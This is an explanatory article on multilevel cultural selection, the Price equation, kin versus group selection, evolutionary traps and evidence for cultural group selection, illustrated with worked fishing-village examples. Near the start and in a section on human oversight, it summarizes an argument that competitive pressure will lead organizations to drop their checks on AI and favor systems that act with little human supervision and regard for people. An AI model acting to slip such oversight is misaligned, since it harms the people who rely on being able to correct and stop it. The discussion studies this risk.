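# Multilevel cultural selection, human evolutionary traps and arguments about AI competition

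## Cultural evolution, levels of selection and evolutionary traps

Multilevel cultural selection is the theory that human practices spread or die out through competition at several levels, both among people within a group and among groups such as villages, firms and states. Some researchers use it to explain how human societies grew so large and why they struggle to protect what they share. A related argument has since entered the debate about artificial intelligence (AI).

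The claim about societies comes from sustainability science. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that competition between human groups favored large societies that took more and more from their surroundings, until human activity dominated the planet's ecosystems, a condition they call the Anthropocene. Looking after the atmosphere and oceans will probably require global laws and technical systems, and they think the competition that built today's societies will work against such systems.

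*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) presents the fullest version of the argument about AI. It argues that companies and armed forces under pressure from rivals will hand more and more decisions to AI systems and check them less, because organizations that hold back will fall behind. The systems that spread furthest may then be ones that act with little human supervision and little regard for people.

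Both claims assume that selection can shape things other than plants and animals.

### Selection without genes

Evolution by natural selection has three conditions: the members of a population must differ (variation), offspring must resemble their parents in the features that differ (heredity), and some variants must survive longer or leave more offspring than others (differences in fitness). The geneticist Richard Lewontin wrote the best-known version of this list, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the same three conditions at the core of later versions.

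Natural selection does not require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) explains that selection needs offspring to resemble their parents, but that the resemblance can have any cause, including learning. Darwin thought that the survival of favored words in a language was literally natural selection.

A bread recipe can meet all three conditions. Suppose some households in a town let their dough rise for an hour and others leave it overnight. Children and neighbors learn by watching, so their loaves resemble their teachers'. If the overnight loaf stays fresh longer, more people ask how to make it and fewer stop making it, and after some years most of the town bakes that way. This spread involves no genetic change and doesn't require anyone to compare the two methods.

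Cultural evolution resembles biological evolution only loosely. Someone who tastes a friend's sponge cake may go home and bake a similar one from a recipe they already knew. The cakes are then alike for a reason other than copying. People also make many mistakes when they copy. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd showed in a 1998 model that these mistakes matter less than one might expect, because when people tend to do what most others do, a common practice stays common even though each learner copies it badly. Other critics reject the whole comparison. In 1999, Lewontin and Joseph Fracchia denied that culture has any real counterpart to reproduction or selection, and complained that evolutionary accounts leave out the power relations and particular histories that explain why societies change.

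That complaint has some force against anyone who treats ideas as organisms with interests of their own. It has less force against the weaker view that most researchers in the field now hold, which is only that tracking how common different practices are and how people pick them up can explain a good deal. This view also leaves room for human choice. One can describe the rise of a scientific theory as a fit idea outcompeting others or as scientists accepting it because it predicts well, and the two descriptions are compatible.

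### Social learning and cumulative culture

Culture is inherited through social learning, which is learning influenced by others through imitation, conversation or teaching. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines culture as any information that people acquire socially, from skills and beliefs to the rules of institutions. Individual learning comes from dealing with the world directly, but the two are hard to separate in practice because earlier generations built most of the world that people encounter.

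People inherit genes only from their parents, at conception, but they learn throughout life from teachers, friends and strangers as well as parents, so a practice can spread through a population within a generation. It can spread even if it reduces the number of children its followers have. Celibacy is the standard example, since priests and monks can pass it on to pupils. People prefer to copy those with prestige. They also tend to conform to the majority around them, which can keep neighboring groups different from each other.

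Other animals learn socially too. *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* describes several cases, including minnows that learn from one another which predators to fear. Cumulative culture, however, seems peculiar to humans. Each generation improves on what it received, so skills and tools build up beyond what anyone could invent alone. Mesoudi illustrates this with the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Peter Richerson and colleagues use cumulative culture to explain why humans began to affect the whole planet so late. The human genus is about 2.5 million years old and our species about 300,000, and for most of that time people were rather ordinary and even rare animals. Richerson and colleagues believe this changed because accumulated knowledge can at some point begin to grow faster than exponentially.

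### What fitness means for a practice, a firm or a state

In biology, fitness is roughly an organism's expected success in surviving and leaving descendants. Cultural fitness is harder to define. Ramsey and De Block's *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* collects several incompatible definitions, which differ even on what has the fitness. Under some, fitness belongs to a person and measures how likely others are to take that person as a model. Under others, it belongs to a practice and measures how likely the practice is to last and gain new followers. A baker whom everyone imitates is fit in the first sense and a recipe that everyone uses is fit in the second, so an argument can go wrong if it switches between the two.

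The concept of cultural fitness also risks circularity, because if "fit" just means "widespread", then saying that fit practices become widespread is empty. The biologist David Sloan Wilson used the opening notes of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as an example. Calling them a powerful cultural item because they are common explains nothing. An explanation needs a reason for the spread that can be checked separately, as with the bread that stays fresh. Ramsey and De Block think that the concept survives this and other objections. For instance, they would measure how common a practice becomes over a period of time, which avoids having to say what a cultural generation is. Their defense shows that the concept is coherent but leaves open whether theories of cultural evolution explain much.

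For a firm, fitness can mean staying in business, growing, or having other firms copy its methods. For a state, it can mean surviving wars, gaining people and territory, or having its institutions adopted abroad. Firms and states seldom have anything like offspring, so their fitness depends mostly on survival, growth and imitation. The fitness of a practice can also differ from that of the organizations that use it. For example, a management fad may spread from firm to firm while costing each of them money.

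A practice can be fit in any of these senses without making people better off. It can spread because it helps its adopters win wars or markets and still make lives worse, and both claims depend on that possibility.

### Levels of selection

A level of selection is a kind of unit, such as persons, firms or states, where differences between units affect which traits become more common. Selection can act at several levels at once, and it can favor a trait at one level while disfavoring it at another.

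Suppose two villages each fish their own lake. A fisher who takes less than he could leaves more fish for everyone, but only he goes home with a smaller catch. Within each village, greedier fishers catch more, their neighbors imitate them, and restraint declines. But a village where many people hold back keeps its lake stocked, while a village where few do runs out of fish. The village with fish grows and attracts migrants, and other villages may adopt its rules. Competition between villages therefore spreads restraint, even though it declines within each one.

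A restrained trait is a practice that puts its holder at a disadvantage but benefits a wider group. Heavy fishing does the reverse, because one household keeps the whole gain while everyone shares the loss. Which kind of trait spreads overall depends on how strong selection is within groups and between groups. The Price equation, a mathematical identity, makes this comparison exact.

The levels are also nested: a firm is a group of employees and a member of an industry, just as a state is a group of citizens and a member of the international system. Cooperation at one level can therefore do damage at the next level up. For example, a trawler company whose crew cooperates perfectly may be better at overfishing as a result. Much of the argument about societies depends on this conflict between levels.

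Some practices belong to a group rather than to any individual, such as a community's water quota, which individual farmers obey. Waring and colleagues call these group-level cultural traits. They divide the ones that concern the environment into traits for extraction, such as irrigation systems and forest-harvesting machines, and traits for management, such as water quotas and pesticide laws.

Researchers disagree about how much selection between groups has contributed to human cooperation. Mesoudi notes that biologists typically reject explanations of cooperation that rely on it, though some researchers argue that conformity and shared norms make human culture a special case.

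### Evolutionary traps

Selection on genes or culture adapts responses to past conditions. An evolutionary trap arises when conditions change and a response that once helped an animal begins to harm it, usually because a cue that used to be reliable is now misleading.

Seabirds that eat plastic are the textbook case of an evolutionary trap. Some find food by following the scent of dimethyl sulfide, a compound important in marine food webs. Experiments in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds* showed that small pieces of plastic left in the sea give off the same scent. Species that follow this scent are nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as species that do not, according to *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016), an account of the research. The species may differ in other ways, but the scent provides a believable mechanism.

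In *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap*, Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades reviewed records of at least 1,565 species eating plastic. They proposed that three things determine whether an animal eats it: how much plastic is around, how closely its cues overlap with those of food, and how readily the animal accepts a doubtful item. An animal that is too fussy starves, so some mistakes are unavoidable, and a hungry animal should make more of them. Biologists distinguish a severe trap, in which the animal prefers the harmful option, from a milder equal-preference trap, in which it cannot tell the harmful option from the good one. Santos and colleagues found it hard to say which kind plastic is. In many laboratory studies, animals preferred food or showed no preference, but in some they preferred plastic.

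Insects gathering around a lamp are a subtler case of an evolutionary trap. *Why flying insects gather at artificial light* (Fabian, Sondhi et al., 2024) reports 477 field recordings, along with laboratory tracking of moths and dragonflies fitted with tiny markers. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the light with their backs tilted toward it, rather than steering toward it as is usually assumed. The sky has been the brightest thing in view for as long as insects have flown, so turning their backs to the light was a good way to stay upright. Near a lamp, the same reflex makes them circle, or flips them over when they pass above it. When the researchers bounced the light off a white sheet overhead, spreading it out like the sky, the insects flew normally underneath.

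An evolutionary trap differs from a collective action problem, in which each member gains by acting one way, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all acted otherwise. The two are easy to confuse, but a useful test is whether an individual who changes course alone ends up better off. A seabird that stops eating plastic does, even if every other seabird carries on, so better information would help it. The fishers on the lake face a collective action problem, and they need not be mistaken about anything. A fisher who stops overfishing alone gives up income and barely slows the decline of the stock, and so needs an agreement that others will keep.

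When researchers extend the idea of a trap to people, they tend not to separate the two kinds. *Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024) defines a global trap for humanity as something that began as a useful adaptation, harms or could harm human well-being worldwide, and is hard to leave because of some mechanism. It judges harm by well-being because the meaning of fitness for a cultural species is disputed. Its example for individuals, overeating sugar, is close to the seabird's mistake. But its fourteen global traps also cover "selfish states" that pursue short-term interests, and it notes that many countries currently benefit from not cooperating on sustainability. Those countries are in the fisher's position. The broad definition suits a survey of global dangers, but it can obscure which remedy a given danger needs.

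### Human oversight and AI autonomy

In the argument about AI, the practice at risk is human oversight, meaning people's practical ability to understand, correct and stop what an AI system does. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as deliberately monitoring the system and intervening when something is wrong. Intervening requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to take it. For example, a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans might have a senior radiologist audit the diagnoses and a safety officer watch for a decline in the system's accuracy. If the radiologist has no time to check the diagnoses or no authority to overrule the system, the hospital lacks oversight even if it can blame someone for errors.

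AI autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving its steps. A program that drafts an email for someone to read and send has little autonomy, while a system that plans and runs a marketing campaign with access to a bank account has a great deal.

Autonomy and oversight are in tension but are not strict opposites. The European Union's AI Act requires that people "effectively" oversee high-risk systems, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets an overseer as someone outside the ordinary chain of decisions who is ready to step in. Such a person may do more good than one who approves every decision without reading it. A fairly autonomous system can therefore remain under real oversight if someone can follow what it does and stop it in time. Oversight gets harder as the system takes more steps, works faster, and acts in ways that people find difficult to interpret.

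A firm might give up oversight for either of the reasons that the seabird and the fisher illustrate. Hendrycks imagines overseers who check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop after months of finding nothing to correct. If the clean record is a poor guide to how the system will handle its next, harder tasks, the firm has misread a cue, and better testing could correct the mistake. Another firm may understand the danger but drop its checks because its competitors have dropped theirs, and testing alone will not change that decision.

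## How selection within and between groups is calculated

In the fishing villages described earlier, restraint declines inside each village but spreads when villages compete. The Price equation shows which effect is larger. George Price published it in 1970 and extended it to several levels of selection in 1972. In 1975, the biologist W. D. Hamilton used it to analyze competition between groups.

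### The Price equation

The average of a trait can change in two ways, which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) calls selection and transmission. Selection occurs when people with more of the trait have more successors than others, and transmission occurs when successors differ from the people they learned from. For example, selection makes baking more careful if careful bakers train more apprentices than careless ones, while transmission makes it less careful if apprentices tend to be sloppier than their teachers. Price showed that the two effects always add up to the total change.

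The two-level version treats each group as if it were an individual. A village's trait is the share of its members who hold back, and anything that changes this share inside the village counts as transmission. The equation is then:

$$\Delta\bar{p}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(W_k,P_k)+\mathrm{E}(W_k\,\Delta P_k)}{\bar{w}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\bar{p}$ is the share of restrained people in the whole population, and $\Delta\bar{p}$ is the change in that share over one round.
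- $P_k$ is the share of restrained people in group $k$, and $\Delta P_k$ is its change.
- $W_k$ is the average fitness of the members of group $k$, and $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of everyone.
- Cov is the covariance across groups. To find it, take how far each group's fitness is from the average, multiply by how far its restrained share is from the average, and then average these products. It is positive if groups with more restrained members do better.
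- E is the average across groups. If groups differ in size, larger ones get more weight in both Cov and E.

The change in the trait's average frequency is the sum of two terms, divided by mean fitness. The first term is the covariance between a group's fitness and the trait's frequency in that group. The second is the average change in frequency within groups, weighted by group fitness because fitter groups supply more of the next population.

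*The Price equation program* (2018) interprets the covariance as selection between groups and the other term as selection between individuals within them. For culture, the within-group term can also include changes that selection didn't cause. If a sermon persuades half a village to fish less, the share of villagers who limit their fishing rises even though nobody has copied a more successful neighbor.

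Nothing in the equation refers to genes. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) applies it to teams, departments and firms, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the one-level version as a step toward a model of AI systems.

### Two villages, then one

Suppose North village and South village have 100 fishers each, and 80 in North and 20 in South limit their catch. A fisher's fitness is the number of pupils who learn to fish the way that fisher does. Every fisher has a base fitness of 10, and limiting the catch lowers that by 1. Because restraint keeps the lake stocked, every fisher in a village also gains 5 times the share of that village's fishers who limit their catch. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.

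| | North | South | Both villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained share at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Fitness of a restrained fisher | 10 − 1 + 4 = 13 | 10 − 1 + 1 = 10 | 12.4 on average |
| Fitness of an unrestrained fisher | 10 + 4 = 14 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11.6 on average |
| Average fitness | 13.2 | 10.8 | 12 |
| Restrained pupils | 1,040 | 200 | 1,240 |
| All pupils | 1,320 | 1,080 | 2,400 |
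| Restrained share afterwards | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

Restraint becomes less common within each village but more common overall. An unrestrained fisher always has exactly one more pupil than a restrained neighbor. But most restrained fishers live in North, where both kinds of fisher have more pupils, so across both villages restrained fishers average 12.4 pupils and unrestrained ones 11.6.

The equation splits the change in the restrained share into a between-group term and a within-group term. North's fitness is 1.2 above average and its restrained share is 0.3 above average, so their product is 0.36. South is below average by the same amounts, so its product is also 0.36. The covariance is the mean of the two products, 0.36, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 12 gives a between-group term of +0.030. Within North, the restrained share falls by 0.0121, and multiplying this change by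 North's fitness of 13.2 gives −0.16. Within South, the share falls by 0.0148, and multiplying this change by South's fitness of 10.8 also gives −0.16. The mean is therefore −0.16, and dividing it by 12 gives a within-group term of −0.013. The two terms add up to +0.017, which is the rise from 50% to 51.7%.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson compared this pattern to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Their example was graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall but not within individual departments, because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. Gardner thinks this is a poor comparison, because North does well as a result of its members holding back, while women's applications did not cause Berkeley's departments to reject more people.

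If all 200 fishers instead live in one village on one lake and half of them hold back, everyone gains 2.5. Restrained fishers have a fitness of 11.5 and unrestrained ones 12.5, and 1,150 of the 2,400 pupils learn restraint, so its share falls from 50% to 47.9%. Average fitness is still 12, and restraint lowers a fisher's own fitness by as much as before, but the between-group term is zero because there is only one village.

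Even with two villages, the gain is temporary if pupils stay in their teachers' village and the same rules apply every round. Restraint peaks at about 59% after eight rounds and then declines. It falls inside North throughout, and by the eighth round about 84% of all fishers live there, so little competition between villages remains. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) derives a similar result for a general model, in which cooperation in an isolated group decays faster the more cooperators give up and the more members differ. Restraint lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, such as like-minded people leaving to found new villages.

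### What strengthens each side

The result depends most on how much the groups differ. In the example, 36% of the variance in restraint lies between the villages and the rest lies within them. In *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011), the biologist Steven Frank treats the first fraction as the weight on selection between groups and the rest as the weight on selection within them. With these payoffs, restraint increases overall only if more than one fifth of the variance lies between the villages. If the villages had started at 70% and 30%, that fraction would be only 16%, and restraint would fall to 49.6% overall.

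Random migration makes groups more alike. If 10 randomly chosen fishers from each village trade places before the round begins, the shares become 74% and 26%, and restraint rises only to 50.3%. If 20 trade places, it falls to 49.3%. John Maynard Smith calculated in 1976 that an older form of group selection, which relied on whole groups dying out, would fail if each group sent out more than one successful migrant. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* models a different kind of migration, in which groups grow because people move to wherever average payoffs are higher. This favors restraint as long as the newcomers take up local habits.

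Punishment weakens selection within groups. If each village fines its unrestrained members 0.8, their advantage shrinks to 0.2. Restraint then falls only slightly within each village and rises to 53.4% overall. A fine above 1 would make restraint spread even in the merged village, where there is no competition between groups.

The calculation assumes that fining people takes no effort. But someone has to watch the lake and confront offenders, and villagers who leave this to others do better than those who do it. David Sloan Wilson, in *Master Class*, a published conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, argues that punishment therefore only shifts the disadvantage from those who show restraint to those who punish. Birch agrees, except where the punisher benefits overall from punishing. Worker ants of many species, for instance, eat eggs that other workers lay and so get a meal.

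The result also depends on how often each process happens. In the example, villages go through one round of growth for each round of learning. If fishers copied their more successful neighbors three times for every round in which villages grew or shrank, the loss within groups would be roughly −0.04, which is larger than the +0.03 gain between them. People can pick up a new habit in weeks, while a village or a state may take generations to collapse or be replaced. This difference in speed is a serious difficulty for any theory that relies on whole societies replacing one another.

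A positive total also doesn't mean that a village is a well-designed unit. Gardner distinguishes selection between groups, which requires only a covariance, from adaptation of groups, which requires that there be almost no selection within them. That can happen if a group's members are genetically identical or if rules suppress nearly all internal competition. North meets neither condition, and greed keeps spreading there even though it makes the village less successful.

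### Counting people or counting groups

In the example, a village's fitness is the average number of pupils its members have. It could instead be the number of new villages it founds. The philosopher Samir Okasha, building on work by Damuth and Heisler, calls the first approach multilevel selection 1 (MLS1) and the second multilevel selection 2 (MLS2). MLS1 tracks how common restrained people become, and MLS2 tracks how common restrained villages become. *The role of the ecological scaffold*, a study of microbial groups, describes a group's fitness in MLS2 as reflecting its ability to reproduce as a group, independently of how its members fare on average.

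Counting a group's offspring as individuals and counting the groups they form can give different results. Okasha imagines one group that leaves twelve offspring in four groups of three, and another that leaves twelve in three groups of four. The two are equally successful by number of individuals, but the first is more successful by number of groups. Gardner would replace both counts with each group's expected genetic contribution to the distant future. That total is the same whether it is added up by individuals or by groups, and it allows for a group of three possibly having worse prospects than a group of four.

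The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat argues that the choice between MLS1 and MLS2 reflects an observer's perspective and limited knowledge, not two different processes in nature. He still finds the distinction useful for explaining how groups of organisms become organisms themselves, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Modelers sometimes apply both to the same system. *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* applies them to simulated colonies in which selection within colonies tends to work against altruism, so selection among colonies has to make up the loss.

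In human societies, which cultural trait is more successful can depend on whether we count groups or people. Suppose twenty small countries copy one constitution while a single country with ten times their combined population keeps another. The first constitution is ahead by number of countries and the second by number of people. Counting groups seems the natural choice for group-level cultural traits such as water quotas.

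Gardner's solution is harder to apply to traits that institutions preserve. He points out that a breeder can score a bull for milk yield, because the bull passes on genes for milk to his daughters, and that individuals can likewise have a score for a trait that only their group displays. But a country's courts and records may preserve a pollution law through a complete turnover of its population, so it is unclear what score each citizen should get.

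### The dispute over kin selection

Many biologists explain self-sacrifice through kin selection, without mentioning groups. On this account, a gene for helping can spread if the help goes to others who carry the same gene, as relatives often do. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, gives the condition as $rb > c$, where $c$ is the cost to the helper, $b$ is the benefit to the recipient and $r$ is their relatedness. Relatedness originally meant shared ancestry, but theorists now use it for any genetic similarity between those who interact.

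Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the fishing villages if one treats shared habits like shared genes. On average, a restrained fisher lives in a village where 68% hold back, and an unrestrained fisher lives in one where 32% do. The difference, 0.36, is $r$. It equals the fraction of variance that lies between the villages, and Frank shows that this equality holds generally. The product $rb$ is 0.36 × 5 = 1.8, which is more than the cost of 1, so restraint spreads. In the merged village everyone has the same neighbors, so $r$ is zero and restraint declines.

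*Mate limitation and sex ratio evolution* shows how to translate one account into the other:

$$rb-c=(b-c)\,r-c\,(1-r)$$

The left side is Hamilton's rule, and the right side has a between-group part and a within-group part. For the villages, this gives 0.8 = 1.44 − 0.64. Multiplying each number by the total variance in restraint, 0.25, and dividing by the mean fitness of 12 gives back +0.017, +0.030 and −0.013.

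Critics take this to mean that group selection adds nothing. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) quotes a 2008 paper in which Stuart West, Andy Gardner and a colleague called kin selection "the more broadly applicable tool". They found it easier to use and test, and thought talk of group selection often led to confusion and wasted effort.

Their suspicion goes back to 1962, when V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their own breeding so that their group doesn't exhaust its food. Later field studies found that animals reproduced at the rate that gave them the most offspring over a lifetime.

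Gardner also argues that group fitness can't always be meaningfully defined. A parasitic wasp may lay one male and one female egg in a caterpillar, where the siblings compete for food. Kin selection can clearly act on them, but the two sexes reproduce on different scales, and he sees no meaningful way to combine their success into the fitness of a "group". Kin selection analysis also works better when individuals interact with overlapping sets of neighbors instead of in distinct groups, because the standard two-level equation requires every individual to belong to exactly one group.

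David Sloan Wilson's reply is that Hamilton's rule gives the right answer but hides why it is right. He imagines a rare gene for altruism that half the siblings in one brood inherit. It spreads through the population if half the benefit exceeds the cost. Yet within that brood, the selfish siblings receive help without giving any, and they do better than the altruists. Altruism spreads only because broods that contain it outdo broods that don't. Wilson says that Hamilton himself recognized this when he encountered the Price equation. Birch objects that one can correctly attribute the spread of altruism either to differences in inclusive fitness between individuals or to differences in fitness between groups, and sees no reason to think that one description hides what the other reveals. (Inclusive fitness adds up an individual's effects on its own reproduction and on that of others, weighted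 by relatedness.)

Most specialists now accept that the two accounts are mathematically equivalent, according to Birch and Okasha. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner concludes that the long debate was "largely over nothing". Some specialists still disagree, and Birch and Okasha trace much of the disagreement to two versions of Hamilton's rule. In one version, $b$ and $c$ are fixed payoffs, and the rule can fail when the value of one individual's help depends on what others do. In the other, they are slopes fitted to data from the whole population, and the rule always holds. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson meant the version with fixed payoffs when they wrote in 2010 that the rule "almost never holds". Some of their opponents meant the fitted version when they replied that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions.

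Calculations based on kin selection and group selection give the same change in a trait, but this does not settle what causes the change. Birch would therefore reserve "kin selection" for cases with real family relationships, and "group selection" for cases with stable, clearly bounded groups. Both would be matters of degree, and a process could involve both or neither. This distinction seems helpful for human societies, where thousands of unrelated people may share a practice because they live under one government. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of the evidence on people, treats the two accounts as different perspectives on one process. On either account, restraint requires restrained people to interact mostly with one another.

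### What the equation leaves out

The Price equation is an identity, so it is true of any two populations, whatever caused the difference between them, just as a household's savings always equal its income minus its spending. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) recounts that Nowak and Roger Highfield criticized it as a mere tautology, while Frank considers its generality a strength. The equation can show that an argument has left something out, but it can't predict anything without facts about fitness. The forecast for North and South came from the assumed cost of 1 and benefit of 5, not from the equation itself.

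The same limitation applies to the version of Hamilton's rule that always holds. Fitting its costs and benefits requires knowing how many offspring everyone had. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that the change in the trait is known by then, so the method yields no new predictions.

Readers can also draw wrong conclusions about causes from the fitted numbers. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) simulated a population in which fitness rose with the square of a trait and had no separate linear component. The Price equation with a linear model of fitness still balanced exactly, but it gave a linear effect of 0.984 when the true value was 0. He recommends choosing the version of the equation whose fitness model suits the data. If quantities the model assumes are constant vary with the makeup of the population, the model may be a bad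 choice.

The between-group term can be positive even when belonging to a group has no effect on anyone's fitness. Suppose 80 fishers in North and 20 in South are good at mending nets, which raises a fisher's own fitness from 10 to 11 and affects nobody else. North has more net menders and therefore higher average fitness, so the between-group covariance is positive. It accounts for 36% of the increase in net mending, even though the skill would spread just as fast if everyone lived in one village.

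In real data, the covariance between a trait and a group's success doesn't show whether the trait caused the success. If villages with strict fishing rules prosper, the rules may have made them rich, or their wealth may have let them keep strict rules. Telling the two apart would require finding out what happens when a village adopts or drops the rules.

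## How human groups come to differ and compete, and the evidence for it

In the fishing example, competition spread restraint only while the two villages differed, and the difference didn't last. The cultural evolution researchers Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson think that culture can maintain such differences. If people learn from their neighbors and are punished for breaking local rules, the members of a group may stay similar to each other, and different from the group next door, for a very long time. Socially learned practices can then spread because the groups that hold them grow, survive, win conflicts or attract imitators more than other groups do. Boyd and Richerson call this process cultural group selection.

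Richerson and colleagues (2016) surveyed the evidence in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* and concluded that cultural group selection helps explain why huge numbers of unrelated people cooperate. The survey appeared with 27 commentaries, many of them critical. The theory could fail if customs don't pass down reliably, if groups don't differ enough, or if their customs have little effect on which groups succeed.

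### How groups stay different

Migration quickly makes neighboring groups genetically alike, but it mixes their customs less than their genes. A woman who marries into another village passes half of her genes to each child. However, she may take up the village's customs, and her children will probably learn them from their playmates.

Conformity widens this gap between genes and culture. In this theory, it means copying the majority even more often than its size alone would lead one to expect. Suppose again that 80% of fishers in North village and 20% in South limit their catch, and that in each round 10 random fishers out of 100 in each village trade places. Leave aside the larger catch of the greedy fishers. If each learner copies one villager at random, the gap of 60 percentage points shrinks by a fifth every round, and after ten rounds only about 6 points remain. Now suppose each learner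 looks at three villagers and does what most of them do. If a share $p$ of the village limits its catch, the share among learners is:

$$p'=3p^2-2p^3$$

The first exchange of fishers lowers North's share to 74% and raises South's to 26%. Learning then moves the shares to 83% and 17%. The villages eventually settle at about 94% and 6%, even though fishers keep moving between them. But if 17 or more fishers from each village traded places every round, the villages would become alike despite conformity.

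Conformity protects heavy fishing in South just as it protects restraint in North. In a 1992 model, Boyd and Richerson found that punishment can also preserve almost any norm, useful or not, if it harms punishers little and offenders a lot. Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, describe a norm enforced by punishment among the Turkana, a herding people of northern Kenya. Age mates beat and fine warriors who show cowardice on a cattle raid, and these warriors may get less help when they need it.

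Other customs need little enforcement because everyone does best by doing what others around them do. Once most drivers in a country keep left, a driver who keeps right risks a collision. Two groups in identical surroundings can therefore arrive at different rules by chance and keep them.

A person who sees that another group has better rules may still be unable to adopt them alone. Handley and Mathew imagine one population that forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, and another that forbids stealing only from relatives. The first will probably prosper more. But a herder in the second who stops stealing from everyone gets none of the benefit, because his neighbors still steal from him. To benefit, he has to move to the first population, or most of his own people have to change at once.

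Dialect and dress also slow the mixing of customs, because they show people whom to learn from locally. Institutions would be hard to copy even without these markers, because outsiders seldom see all the rules of, say, a foreign court system working together, and no one can try out such a system alone.

### How practices spread between groups

None of this favors restraint. It only preserves differences, and competition between groups has to do the rest.

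War and collapse are the most dramatic forms of competition. The losing group may disappear even if most of its members survive, because the winners absorb them. The Comanche, for example, enslaved captives, whose families became Comanche within a generation or two.

Groups can also replace one another peacefully by growing at different rates. A study of Protestant churches in the twentieth-century United States found that differences in birth rates changed the churches' relative sizes more than conversions did. Migration has a similar effect when people leave badly governed countries for better governed ones and adopt the local culture.

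The remaining way for a practice to spread is copying. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but German firms persuaded their provincial governments to support university chemists, hired the chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories. By 1900 the German firms dominated the world market. After the Second World War, British and American firms and governments copied the German approach to research on a large scale, so the practice spread without any country replacing another.

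Each route tends to use up the differences it depends on, as the growth of North village did. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that part of the advantage of cooperative groups can also cancel out at the group level. For instance, if a successful village founds new villages nearby, these villages may compete mainly with one another. This makes it harder, though still possible, for cooperation that disadvantages the individual to evolve.

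### How much groups differ

$F_{ST}$ is the fraction of a trait's variation that lies between groups. It is 0 if the trait is distributed the same way in every group, and 1 if everyone within a group has the same form of the trait and no two groups share a form. For the fishing villages it was 0.36.

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighboring countries. They measured cultural differences with the World Values Survey, which asks people about their attitudes and beliefs, and took genetic differences from published estimates. The cultural differences were roughly ten times as large as the genetic ones. Handley and Mathew later found cultural differences of similar size between herding peoples in Kenya.

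By Hamilton's rule, with $F_{ST}$ as the relatedness, a restrained trait spreads only if its benefit to the group is more than $1/F_{ST}$ times its cost to the holder. A tenfold difference in $F_{ST}$ therefore changes the required benefit tenfold. The last column of this table applies the rule to figures that Handley and Mathew report.

| Groups compared | $F_{ST}$ | Benefit needed for each unit of cost |
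|---|---|---|
| Genes: the most different pair among 27 neighboring ethnic groups in Congo | 0.002 | 500 |
| Culture: clans and territorial sections within Kenyan herding peoples | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| Culture: four Kenyan herding peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |
| Culture: the United States or China against other countries | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 |

Few acts of self-sacrifice benefit a group 500 times as much as they harm the individual, but a ratio of five or ten is believable for defending a herd or maintaining a canal. Selection between large groups therefore seems far more plausible for culture than for genes. The figures for clans also suggest that culture adds little to selection between groups that share most of their customs.

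A high $F_{ST}$ doesn't prove that people learned their views from their group. Richerson and colleagues list values for dozens of pairs of groups, from 0.008 for Democrats and Republicans in Georgia on AIDS spending in Africa to 0.612 for Saudis and Lebanese on the role of clergy in politics. The value was 0.421 on taxes, immigration and similar issues between Californians who identified strongly with the Tea Party, a conservative movement, and those who didn't identify with it at all. But people join such a movement because they already hold its views. Differences between countries may reflect income or law as well as learning.

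Customs that follow lines of descent are better evidence of inheritance. In 1995, Guglielmino and colleagues compared 47 cultural traits in 277 African societies. Family and kinship customs tended to match those of societies with related languages, as expected if parents had passed them down. The division of labor between men and women more often matched that of unrelated neighbors, which suggests borrowing. A 2010 study of Austronesian societies, which stretch across Southeast Asia and the Pacific, found that political complexity usually rose and fell one step at a time. The kinship and political patterns both fit inheritance with gradual change, but neither shows that competition between groups caused the change.

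### Clan wars and the rise of states

The best-known estimate of how fast groups replace one another comes from anthropologists' records of clan warfare in New Guinea, which Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson collected in 1995. Peter Turchin summarizes their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans went extinct per 25-year generation. Across the ethnic groups in the sample, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%, which implies that a typical clan lasted about 150 years. The members of a defeated clan usually scattered and joined relatives in other clans, and were seldom massacred.

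Soltis and his colleagues calculated that at these rates a custom that helps groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most groups in a region. That is fast enough to have shaped societies over the ten thousand years since farming began, but far too slow to explain the spread of an institution within a lifetime. The estimate is only an upper limit on the speed, because it assumes that customs decide which clans survive. Counting extinct clans can't establish whether they had worse customs or merely fewer men.

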